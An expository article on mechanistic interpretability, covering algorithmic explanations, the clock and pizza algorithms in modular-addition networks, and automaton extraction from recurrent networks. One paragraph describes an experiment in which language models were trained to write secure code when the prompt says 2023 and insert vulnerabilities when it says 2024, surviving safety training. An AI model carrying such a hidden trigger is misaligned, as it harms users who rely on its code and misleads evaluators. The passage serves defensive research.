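# Explaining neural networks by reverse-engineering their algorithms

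## What it means for a network to run an algorithm

A neural network is a computer program made almost entirely of numbers. Its designers choose the form of the calculation, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method the network uses to get from an input to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of explainable AI that tries to recover that method from the trained network. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define it in *Unboxing the Black Box* as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

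Researchers hope to produce an algorithmic explanation, which is a claim that a particular network carries out a stated step-by-step procedure, together with an account of where in the network each step happens. The proposed procedure is only a candidate algorithm until someone has tested it.

### The parts of a network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes on the way from an input to an output, so they change with the input. The network computes them in layers, each using the results of the one before. In the simplest design, every unit of a layer (a neuron) multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.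 A few such layers in a row make a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. A forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

For example, a very small MLP can compute the distance between any two numbers, x and y. One neuron computes ReLU(x − y), another computes ReLU(y − x), and the output is their sum. For x = 5 and y = 3, the neurons compute 2 and 0, so the output is 2.

Researchers learn a good deal about a network by changing its activations during a run. Ablating an activation means overwriting it, usually with zero or its average value, and letting the rest of the calculation continue. If someone sets the first neuron to zero, the network outputs 0 for the inputs 5 and 3, but its output for 3 and 5 is still correct. Replacing an activation means overwriting it with its value on another input. The first neuron holds 6 on the inputs 9 and 3, and putting that 6 into the run on 5 and 3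 changes the output to 6. Anyone who thought this neuron holds the amount by which x exceeds y could have predicted both results.

Two larger designs matter for what follows. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and after each item it computes a new list of activations, the hidden state, from that item and the previous hidden state. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, has a separate running list of numbers for every position in a text, and each layer adds something to it. This running list is the residual stream. An attention head computes, for each position, how heavily to weight the available positions, and brings over a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

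h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 encodes the input, and the other terms are the contributions of the attention heads and MLPs so far. The formula omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step. The sum is convenient for reverse engineering because a researcher can remove one term and see what the later layers compute from the rest.

### One function, several procedures

A function assigns an output to each input. An algorithm is a procedure for computing that output, and many algorithms can usually compute the same function.

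A loop and a formula can both compute the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The loop adds the numbers one at a time, so for n = 4 its running total goes 1, 3, 6, 10. The formula n(n + 1)/2 multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20, then halves it to get 10. The two methods agree for every n, so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them, but they compute different intermediate values. If someone overwrites the loop's 6 with a 7 just before the last addition, the result becomes 11. The same change can't be made to the formula because it never computes the partial sum 6.

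With neural networks, agreement in behaviour usually extends only to the inputs somebody has tried. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour may rely on very different computations, one using features that generalise and the other using a shortcut that happens to work on the test data. The difference then shows only when the inputs change, which may be after people have started to depend on the model.

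Algorithms also come at different levels of detail. *Mathematical Informatics* (Seiller, 2026) compares two textbook versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version finds remainders by repeated subtraction, so with 17 and 5 it passes through 12 and 7 on the way to 2. The other includes the step of taking the remainder but doesn't specify how. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the looser one, but a program that implements the looser one might find remainders another way. So one program can implement several algorithms, and two people who describe the same network differently may both be right. Their descriptions may also conflict. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) found small networks for which incompatible explanations passed the same tests.

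The standard vocabulary comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for analysing a machine that processes information. The computational level is what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents the quantities involved. The implementation level is the physical machinery. For a computer that adds the numbers from 1 to n, the task belongs to the computational level, the method (a loop or the formula n(n+1)/2) to the algorithmic level, and the chip to the implementation level.

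Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this scheme to neural networks. Their implementation level consists of the matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them, and practically nothing about it remains unknown. Researchers can read every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number they like, which no biologist can do with a cell. In most cases, though, they still don't know what procedure the arithmetic implements.

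### Why the forward pass is not an explanation

A network's forward pass is a step-by-step procedure, and Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) note in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* that the mathematics specifies it completely. A list of every multiplication and addition would be an algorithm that the network certainly runs, so one might object that nothing is missing.

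Seiller deals with exactly this case. His formal definition of an algorithm is a finite graph whose points are stages of a calculation and whose arrows carry operations on data. A network's full list of matrices can meet that definition. He argues that it should nevertheless not count as informative, because people use algorithms to communicate how a calculation works, and a list of all the matrices communicates very little. His remedy is to demand brevity. Choose a function f that grows more slowly than n, in the sense that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. A program P then admits an "f-succinct" algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

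size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

If f is the square root, a program of size one million needs an algorithm of size one thousand or less.

Most programs have no succinct description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. For example, there are 1,048,576 different strings of 20 bits, but only 2,047 strings of ten bits or fewer. If a fixed procedure expands each short string into one long program, the short strings can produce only about one in 500 of the long ones, and this share falls towards zero as programs get longer. Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect a generic setting of a large network's weights to have a succinct algorithm.

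The counting result tells us less about real networks than it may seem to, because trained weights aren't drawn at random. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network which generalises has picked up regularities from its training data, and regularities make a short description possible. The counting result doesn't settle whether a given trained network has such a description. The definition also doesn't provide a threshold for a single network of fixed size. It concerns how sizes grow, and Seiller declines to choose a particular f, so what counts as "much shorter" for that network remains a matter of judgement.

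Brevity also matters for a practical reason. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take 2^784 forms, a number with 237 digits, so nobody can understand an image classifier by going through all its inputs. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, observes that programmers face the same problem with ordinary software and get around it because code compactly describes what a program does on all its inputs. He likens a network's weights to a compiled program, which a machine can run but a person can't easily read, and its activations to the program's memory.

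An explanation needs more than brevity. A zip file is shorter than the text it encodes, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark, it doesn't help anyone understand the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) adds that very different structures can compress the same data, so compression alone doesn't show what, if anything, has become clearer. An explanation also has to state what its parts stand for. Olah's example is the line of code y = x + 5, which is meaningless to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. Someone reverse-engineering a network has no variable names to go on, and must first work out which activations, or combinations of activations, behave like variables.

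### The "what" and the "where"

An algorithmic explanation therefore has two parts, which Méloux and colleagues call the "what" and the "where". The "what" is the algorithm. The "where" is its location in the network, including a rule, called the alignment map, that translates activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. Their example is an imagined vision model that recognises rectangles. Some components detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last one performs a logical AND to confirm that there are four right angles. The alignment map would specify which activations count as "right angle present" and which as "absent".

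For the two parts to fit together, running the network forward by one stage and then translating the activations into variables should give the same result as translating first and then carrying out the corresponding step of the algorithm. In the small distance network, the map takes the first neuron's activation to "how far x exceeds y", and the two results match on every input.

Some researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour being studied, and then try to interpret its parts. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for the algorithm's variables, although Méloux and colleagues knew of no systematic way to choose candidates. Both groups assume that an algorithm simpler than the whole network exists and that a small part of the network runs it.

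The "where" also ties an explanation to one particular network. Engineers sometimes design an architecture so that its layers mirror the successive rounds of a known algorithm. Zhang and colleagues call that interpretation "generic" because it applies whatever the weights are. Ordinary training may leave the weights with no clear relation to the original algorithm. An algorithmic explanation has to be what they call "specific", meaning that it depends on the network's actual weights.

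### Explanations made after training

A post hoc explanation is one made after a model has been trained. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify mechanistic interpretability as post hoc. They contrast it with models that are transparent by design, such as decision trees. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued at length for using transparent models.

A post hoc explanation may fit a network's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about how the network produces it. A researcher who sees what the network does and thinks of a procedure that would do the same has not shown that the network follows that procedure, because many procedures would produce the same behaviour.

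An explanation made after the fact can still be correct, as when a programmer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. But the objection does rule out relying on outputs alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Suppose someone explains the distance network by saying that it squares x − y and takes the square root. This procedure gives the same output as the network on every input, but for 5 and 3 its intermediate value is 4, while the network's neurons hold 2 and 0.

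The comparison is much harder for a real network, and it assumes that the network contains an orderly procedure for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend that assumption for networks that generalise, but they concede that some models may have memorised their answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

### From automata to circuits

In the 1990s, before this kind of work had its present name, some researchers turned trained networks into lists of if-then rules. Others, including Giles and colleagues in 1992 and Omlin and Giles in 1996, extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. Barez and colleagues trace today's circuit research back to the 1992 and 1996 papers. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a table giving the next state for each symbol it reads. For instance, an automaton with two states can track whether a string has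 contained an even or an odd number of 1s. To extract an automaton, the researchers divided the space of possible hidden states into regions, treated each region as a state, and recorded which region followed which as the network read its input.

The current programme took shape in March 2020, when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* studying networks one neuron and one weight at a time. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: networks consist of understandable features, which they defined as directions in the space of a layer's activations; weights connect these features into understandable circuits; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

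Their most detailed example was a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They gave seven lines of evidence for this. Images optimised to excite such a neuron contained curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. The neurons responded as expected to artificial curves, and when the researchers rotated an image, one neuron stopped responding as the next in the family started. The weights leading into a curve detector from an earlier, cruder one were strongly positive along the shape of a curve, so the team could read a detection method from them. Later neurons used the curve detectors to build circles and spirals. The team also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their account of how the neurons worked, and it largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour.

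That last piece of evidence is the most interesting for an algorithmic explanation, because it required the team to write the procedure down in full. The fit was still incomplete. They didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, and they couldn't rule out rare cases in which the neurons respond to something other than a curve. Elsewhere in the same network, they found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron like that can't serve as a single variable in an algorithm, which is one reason researchers look for variables in combinations of neurons.

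### What people want from it

Knowing a network's algorithm can help evaluators find behaviour that their tests miss. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An evaluator who tried only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong, but a complete account of how the model writes code would have to include the branch on the year. Such an account would also help predict behaviour on new inputs, just as someone who knows that a program adds numbers in a loop can predict its output for numbers nobody has tested.

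Debugging is another aim. An engineer who wants to remove one capability and leave the others intact needs to know which components to change. However, Barez and colleagues caution that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm its causal role, and still be unable to control the behaviour reliably.

Some researchers also hope to learn from the models. A network trained on chess or Go may have found methods that its developers didn't anticipate. Olah and colleagues report a modest example from a vision network, where they found neurons that detect fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. They hadn't expected this feature, but it is a sensible way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

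Researchers disagree about how useful this work has been. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) reports growing concern that much interpretability work has had no practical effect, and proposes judging it by the decisions it makes possible. How precise an explanation must be also depends on its intended use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a far more precise one.

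## Reading an algorithm from the weights of a modular-addition network

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock face. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 mod 12 is 2. The task has become the standard test case for reverse-engineering neural networks, partly because it is small enough to check a network on every possible input. Work on it shows how researchers get from weights to a candidate algorithm, and how careful researchers can study very similar networks and disagree about which algorithm they have found.

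### The network and its late success

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers followed by an equals sign. The network gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest score. An embedding, a table of learned weights, first turns each number into 128 activations. Four attention heads bring information about both numbers to the position of the equals sign, an MLP with 512 neurons transforms it, and a final matrix turns the neurons' outputs into logits.

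The team trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and kept the rest for testing. The network soon reached perfect accuracy on the training questions, but its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking. Memorised answers don't help with questions outside the training set, so the jump suggested that the weights contained a general method.

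### From waves to a candidate

The analysis began when Tom Lieberum, one of the team, noticed that the network's activations rise and fall regularly as an input number increases. The usual tool for such patterns is Fourier analysis, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Here a wave of frequency k completes k cycles over the 113 possible inputs. An arbitrary list needs all 56 available frequencies, but the embedding had a noticeable amount of only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

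The same frequencies appeared in different parts of the network. The weights of one attention head varied at frequency 35, and the output of one MLP neuron varied at frequency 42. Across all pairs of inputs, the logits had only 20 sizeable components, all of them products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies.

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency are the coordinates of a point on a circle. So the embedding places the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Once numbers are angles, the obvious way to add them is to add the angles, and the school formulas for doing that consist of exactly the kind of products found in the logits:

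cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, the same trick works once more:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication, but most people now call it the clock algorithm.

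For 8 + 6 mod 12 with a single frequency, k = 1, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their cosines are −0.5 and −1, and their sines are −0.87 and 0. The angle-addition formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which puts it at 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

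In practice, the network needs several frequencies. With modulus 113, any single frequency puts some wrong answer right beside the correct one on the circle, where it scores 0.998 to the correct answer's 1. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens this gap, because an answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. If the five key frequencies count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

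### Checking the clock against the network

So far this is a candidate algorithm that suits the waves. Nanda and colleagues then looked for its individual steps in the weights.

They began at the output end. The matrix that takes the MLP's 512 neurons to the logits could in principle read many different combinations of neurons. In fact ten combinations account for nearly all of it, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and what remains has less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The algorithm also requires these combinations to carry the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For the cosine at frequency 14, the team measured

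44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The two coefficients should be equal, with a minus sign between the terms, and they nearly are. Across all ten combinations, the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. A weighted sum of the five predicted scores explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

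A good fit could still come from a by-product of the real computation, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss, which rises as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability produces a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 433 neurons replaced by their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
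| MLP activations cut down to the ten combinations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Everything outside the key frequencies removed from the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits replaced by the weighted sum of predicted scores | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The ten combinations removed from the MLP activations | 5.27 |

The strongest evidence is in the last row, which shows that the network needs only ten of 512 directions and does worse than guessing without them. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the middle rows suggest that the parts outside the algorithm are mostly noise, but they also mean that the trained network differs slightly from the clean algorithm.

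### How the algorithm forms during training

Once the team knew the key frequencies, they could go back through saved copies of the network and use two measures to find when the algorithm had appeared. Restricted loss measures the network's error when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits, so it falls as the clock algorithm starts to work. Excluded loss measures its error on the training questions when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

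For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. The clock algorithm formed gradually between 1,400 and 9,400, when excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved. The network's answers to test questions suddenly improved between 9,400 and 14,000, as it lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights, because the clock algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar.

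These measures can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. The team could not predict when the jump would happen.

More recently, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explained where the frequencies come from by studying a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. At the start of training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. All the frequencies grow, but a frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if its waves in the neuron's input and output weights are better aligned. The gap between the fastest-growing frequency and the others widens exponentially, so the neuron ends up with only that one. A different random start therefore gives different frequencies even when the algorithm is the same.

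The training method also affects which neurons carry out the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with a range of training rules, and every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer used the equivalent of 154 of its 256 neurons. When the researchers made the learning signal equally strong for every neuron, the layer used 254, and test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The same description of the algorithm could serve for both networks, but each would need its own account of which neurons carry it out.

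### A second algorithm for the same task

The clock algorithm has to multiply, since its formulas contain products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Attention can do this because an attention head multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on the other positions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one in which every position always received the same weight. With constant attention, the heads can only add the two embeddings. That network still learned the task and still placed the numbers on circles.

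Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives the point midway between them, which lies inside the circle. Its coordinates follow from the formulas for sums of cosines and sines:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies in the direction of half the angle the network needs, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. Every pair of inputs with the same answer therefore has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. The regions nearest to each line look like pizza slices, which is why the method is called the "pizza algorithm".

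To get from half the angle to the whole angle, the network can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The two agree exactly at 0°, 45° and 90°, while at 22.5° they are 0.54 and 0.71. ReLU neurons produce absolute values easily: the small distance network described earlier computes |x − y| with two of them. The resulting score for an answer c is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

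which is the clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

For 8 + 6 mod 12, the points at 240° and 180° have their midpoint at 210°, at a distance of 0.87 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, so the answer is again 2. The scores are all multiplied by cos 30°, also 0.87, so they shrink a little but their ranking stays the same. But 9 and 3 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, the factor is 0, and every answer scores 0. The same happens with 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, although the correct answers are all different. A clock still gives the right answer for 9 + 3, because adding 270° and 90° gives 360°, which is back at 0.

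### Telling a clock from a pizza

Both of Zhong and colleagues' networks answered every question correctly, so accuracy couldn't distinguish them. The researchers instead tested a prediction based on the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, that the correct answer's score should depend on the difference between the inputs in a pizza network but not in a clock. They summarised this as "distance irrelevance", which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the difference doesn't matter. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

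They also measured how sensitive each score is to small changes in the two embeddings. A pizza adds the embeddings before doing anything else, so a small change to either has the same effect. In a clock, the effect of changing one number's embedding depends on the other number. On average, the two sensitivities had a similarity of 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

The most convincing test kept only one circle of the embedding, removing the other frequencies that normally compensate for a pair of inputs that one frequency handles badly. Overall accuracy in the constant-attention network fell to 33%, and at certain differences between a and b it fell to zero, as the pizza formula predicts. Accuracy in the other network didn't depend on the difference. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's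 logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention somewhere between constant and ordinary. Those closer to constant mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those closer to ordinary mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed attention closer to ordinary to learn the clock algorithm. The researchers attribute this to extra width helping the linear layers more than attention. Some networks seemed to be hybrids, with different circles playing different roles.

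This applies only to networks that place numbers on circles. By the team's strict criterion, 34% of their one-layer transformers did so, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and the team left their algorithms for later study.

### Different at one level, alike at another

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the answer to 8 + 6 mod 12 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so it is 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists, so the answer is 2.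 Mathematicians call these evenly spaced lists cosets.

A neuron can detect a coset if its wave has the right frequency. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they have no such cosets. McCracken and colleagues propose that the network instead uses approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. With modulus 67 and frequency 11, for example, 0, 6 and 12 are each 1/67 of a turn from the next, so the neuron responds to them with similar strength. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the correct answer is the one that all the groupings support.

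The procedure needs few frequencies, and if they are chosen at random, the number grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The team's formula implies that, for modulus 113, six frequencies give a 95% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the first layer's neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. The number of frequencies did grow logarithmically with the modulus, except in one-layer MLPs without a trainable embedding, which used every available frequency. The team doesn't know why these networks differ. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

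On this view, Zhong's team and Nanda's team both described their networks correctly, but at a lower level than the approximate Chinese Remainder procedure. That procedure combines several frequencies that each narrow down the answer. Like the looser version of Euclid's method, it leaves one step open, in this case how to compute the score for a single frequency. Clocks and pizzas both fit the procedure but compute that score differently.

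The broader description, that a network runs an approximate Chinese Remainder procedure, covers more networks because it specifies less. It omits the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so someone who knew only this description couldn't predict that the network is prone to errors on opposite pairs. Whether two networks "run the same algorithm" therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison, and predicting errors requires the more detailed description.

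Some of the same researchers have since made the stronger claim that the two kinds of network are also much alike at the lower level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had published, looking at the MLP's inputs just before the ReLU. In both, the neurons for one frequency traced out a flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. A true clock would have produced a circle. The researchers also proved that a pure clock can't arise at this point if each neuron simply adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b* and the two waves' phases follow the same distribution. These conditions almost always held when they trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The values of Zhong's two measures overlapped between networks with constant and ordinary attention,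 so neither measure always distinguishes the two types.

This weakens the idea of two sharply separate algorithms, but the new study still found that the two designs differ on average, especially in their sensitivity to the two embeddings. It also found that a few neurons in the ordinary-attention networks carry a wave in a + b, as a clock would. The two teams used different criteria, with Zhong and colleagues defining a pizza by the pattern in its outputs and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues comparing shapes inside the first layer. Two networks can share a disc in that layer even if only one of them fails at particular differences between a and b when reduced to a single circle.

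### Multiplication and other groups

The clock was easy to spot because ordinary Fourier analysis suits addition. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found every frequency in use and no clear pattern, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the apparent messiness came from the analysis. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1.

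Nguyen trained a transformer like Nanda's on multiplication modulo 113 and ordered the numbers by their exponents before looking for waves. Four clear frequencies appeared that were absent in the usual order. Before reordering, none of the 512 MLP neurons had more than 85% of its energy at a single frequency; afterward, 496 did. The same structure appeared for ten different primes and in about 80% of random starts. Nguyen looked only for patterns and did not run removal experiments like those of Nanda and colleagues. Still, the result is a useful warning for anyone who fails to find an algorithm, since a simple procedure can look like noise in the wrong coordinates. Nguyen could choose the right coordinates because the mathematics of the task was known, which may not be true of less tidy problems.

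Addition and multiplication modulo a prime both form groups, which are sets whose elements can combine in pairs and undo one another. The ways of shuffling a deck of cards form another group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks handle any group by turning each element into a matrix and multiplying the matrices, much as a clock turns numbers into rotations. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on shuffles and found circuits built on cosets instead. McCracken and colleagues take this as support for their account and conjecture that approximate cosets will appear for every group.

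He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved part of this account in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They analysed a two-layer network trained on the full table of any finite group, and proved that each neuron almost surely settles on one irreducible representation, which is a way of writing the group's elements as matrices that doesn't split into smaller ones. For modular addition, these representations are the single frequencies. The proof assumes neurons that square their input and a simplified form of training. The researchers also show how the neurons together produce the right answer, but only for groups in which the order of combination doesn't matter, so people can still disagree about the algorithm as a whole for other groups.

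*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes similar waves in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

### Inside the MLP

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues knew what went into the MLP and what came out, but not how the neurons turned one into the other. Zhong and colleagues knew that the MLP in a pizza network must double an angle, and confirmed by running every input that it does, but not how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the MLP doubles the angle, using networks with constant attention.

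Each neuron has a main frequency and a phase φ, which says how far its wave is shifted. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its outgoing weight to the answer c also follows a wave, and Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase of this wave is almost exactly 2φ. They noticed too that the phases of the neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The score for c is then a sum of many terms of the form

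ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

with φ taking evenly spaced values. That is how one estimates the area under a curve with thin rectangles, and each neuron supplies one rectangle. The exact area, with φ running over the full circle, is ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the algorithm needs. The doubling works because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates a component at twice the frequency. The doubled phases make these components add up across neurons, while the original waves cancel out.

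In the network they studied most closely, the sum differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%. They could use the integral to bound the MLP's error without trying every input. They then trained networks from 151 random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those networks. The explanation therefore fits most of the networks, but a sizeable minority depart from it in some way.

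Yip and colleagues also found something awkward for anyone who identifies algorithms from outputs. Their networks had constant attention and should have been pizzas, yet the clock formula fitted the logits better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86. The reason was a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

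which is largest for opposite numbers, just where the pizza score vanishes. The second wave fills in the pizza's weak spot and makes its outputs look like a clock's. When the researchers kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula had an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85. Zhong and colleagues had found a term of the same form in their own pizza network, but judged that it mattered little to the final predictions. The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported for the clock formula is weaker evidence in this light, at least when taken without their other tests.

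He et al. found the same doubled phases in their attention-free networks for modular addition, and they describe the sum over neurons as a majority vote. Each neuron favours the right answer but adds its own errors, most of which cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Their formula assumes that the neurons square their inputs and that the spread is perfectly even, and it still has two false peaks, at 2a and 2b. For 8 + 6 mod 23, 16 and 12 each receive about half as much support as the correct answer, 14.

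Their account also predicts that only the |x| part of the ReLU should matter. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part should cancel across neurons. They tested this by replacing the ReLU with other functions after training, without adjusting any weights. With |x| or x², which treat positive and negative inputs alike, the network still answered every question correctly. With x³, which doesn't, its accuracy fell to 3.6%, slightly below chance for 23 possible answers.

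## Extracting a program automatically

The researchers who studied modular addition did much of the work by hand, and they recognised the clock algorithm because they already knew how to add angles. Others have tried to automate the whole process of turning a trained network into a program. Most start with small networks trained on a single task, where anyone can check the program against the right answers.

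### Automata from recurrent networks

The earliest automatic methods, from the 1990s, extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden activation into equal intervals and treated every combination of intervals as a possible state. Their networks had eight hidden activations. With 50 activations, even two intervals each give 2^50 combinations, about a million billion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried the method on networks of that size and larger. After 1,000 seconds it had not produced a complete automaton, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states.

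Weiss and colleagues instead used L*, a 1987 procedure that learns an automaton by querying a teacher. One type of query checks whether a particular string belongs to the language, and running a network trained to accept or reject strings gives the answer directly. The other type checks whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network can't settle this, because there are infinitely many strings to try. The method approximates the answer by building a second, rougher automaton from regions of the network's hidden states, starting with a single region. Whenever the two automata disagree about a string, the method runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* uses the string as a counterexample to revise it. If the rougher automaton was wrong, the method splits one of its regions in two.

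On a common benchmark of seven small languages, the method found the right automaton for each in under two seconds. It also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise balanced brackets and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, yet the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another network correctly classified all 42,000 of its training and test strings, which included simple email addresses and near misses, but the method soon found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

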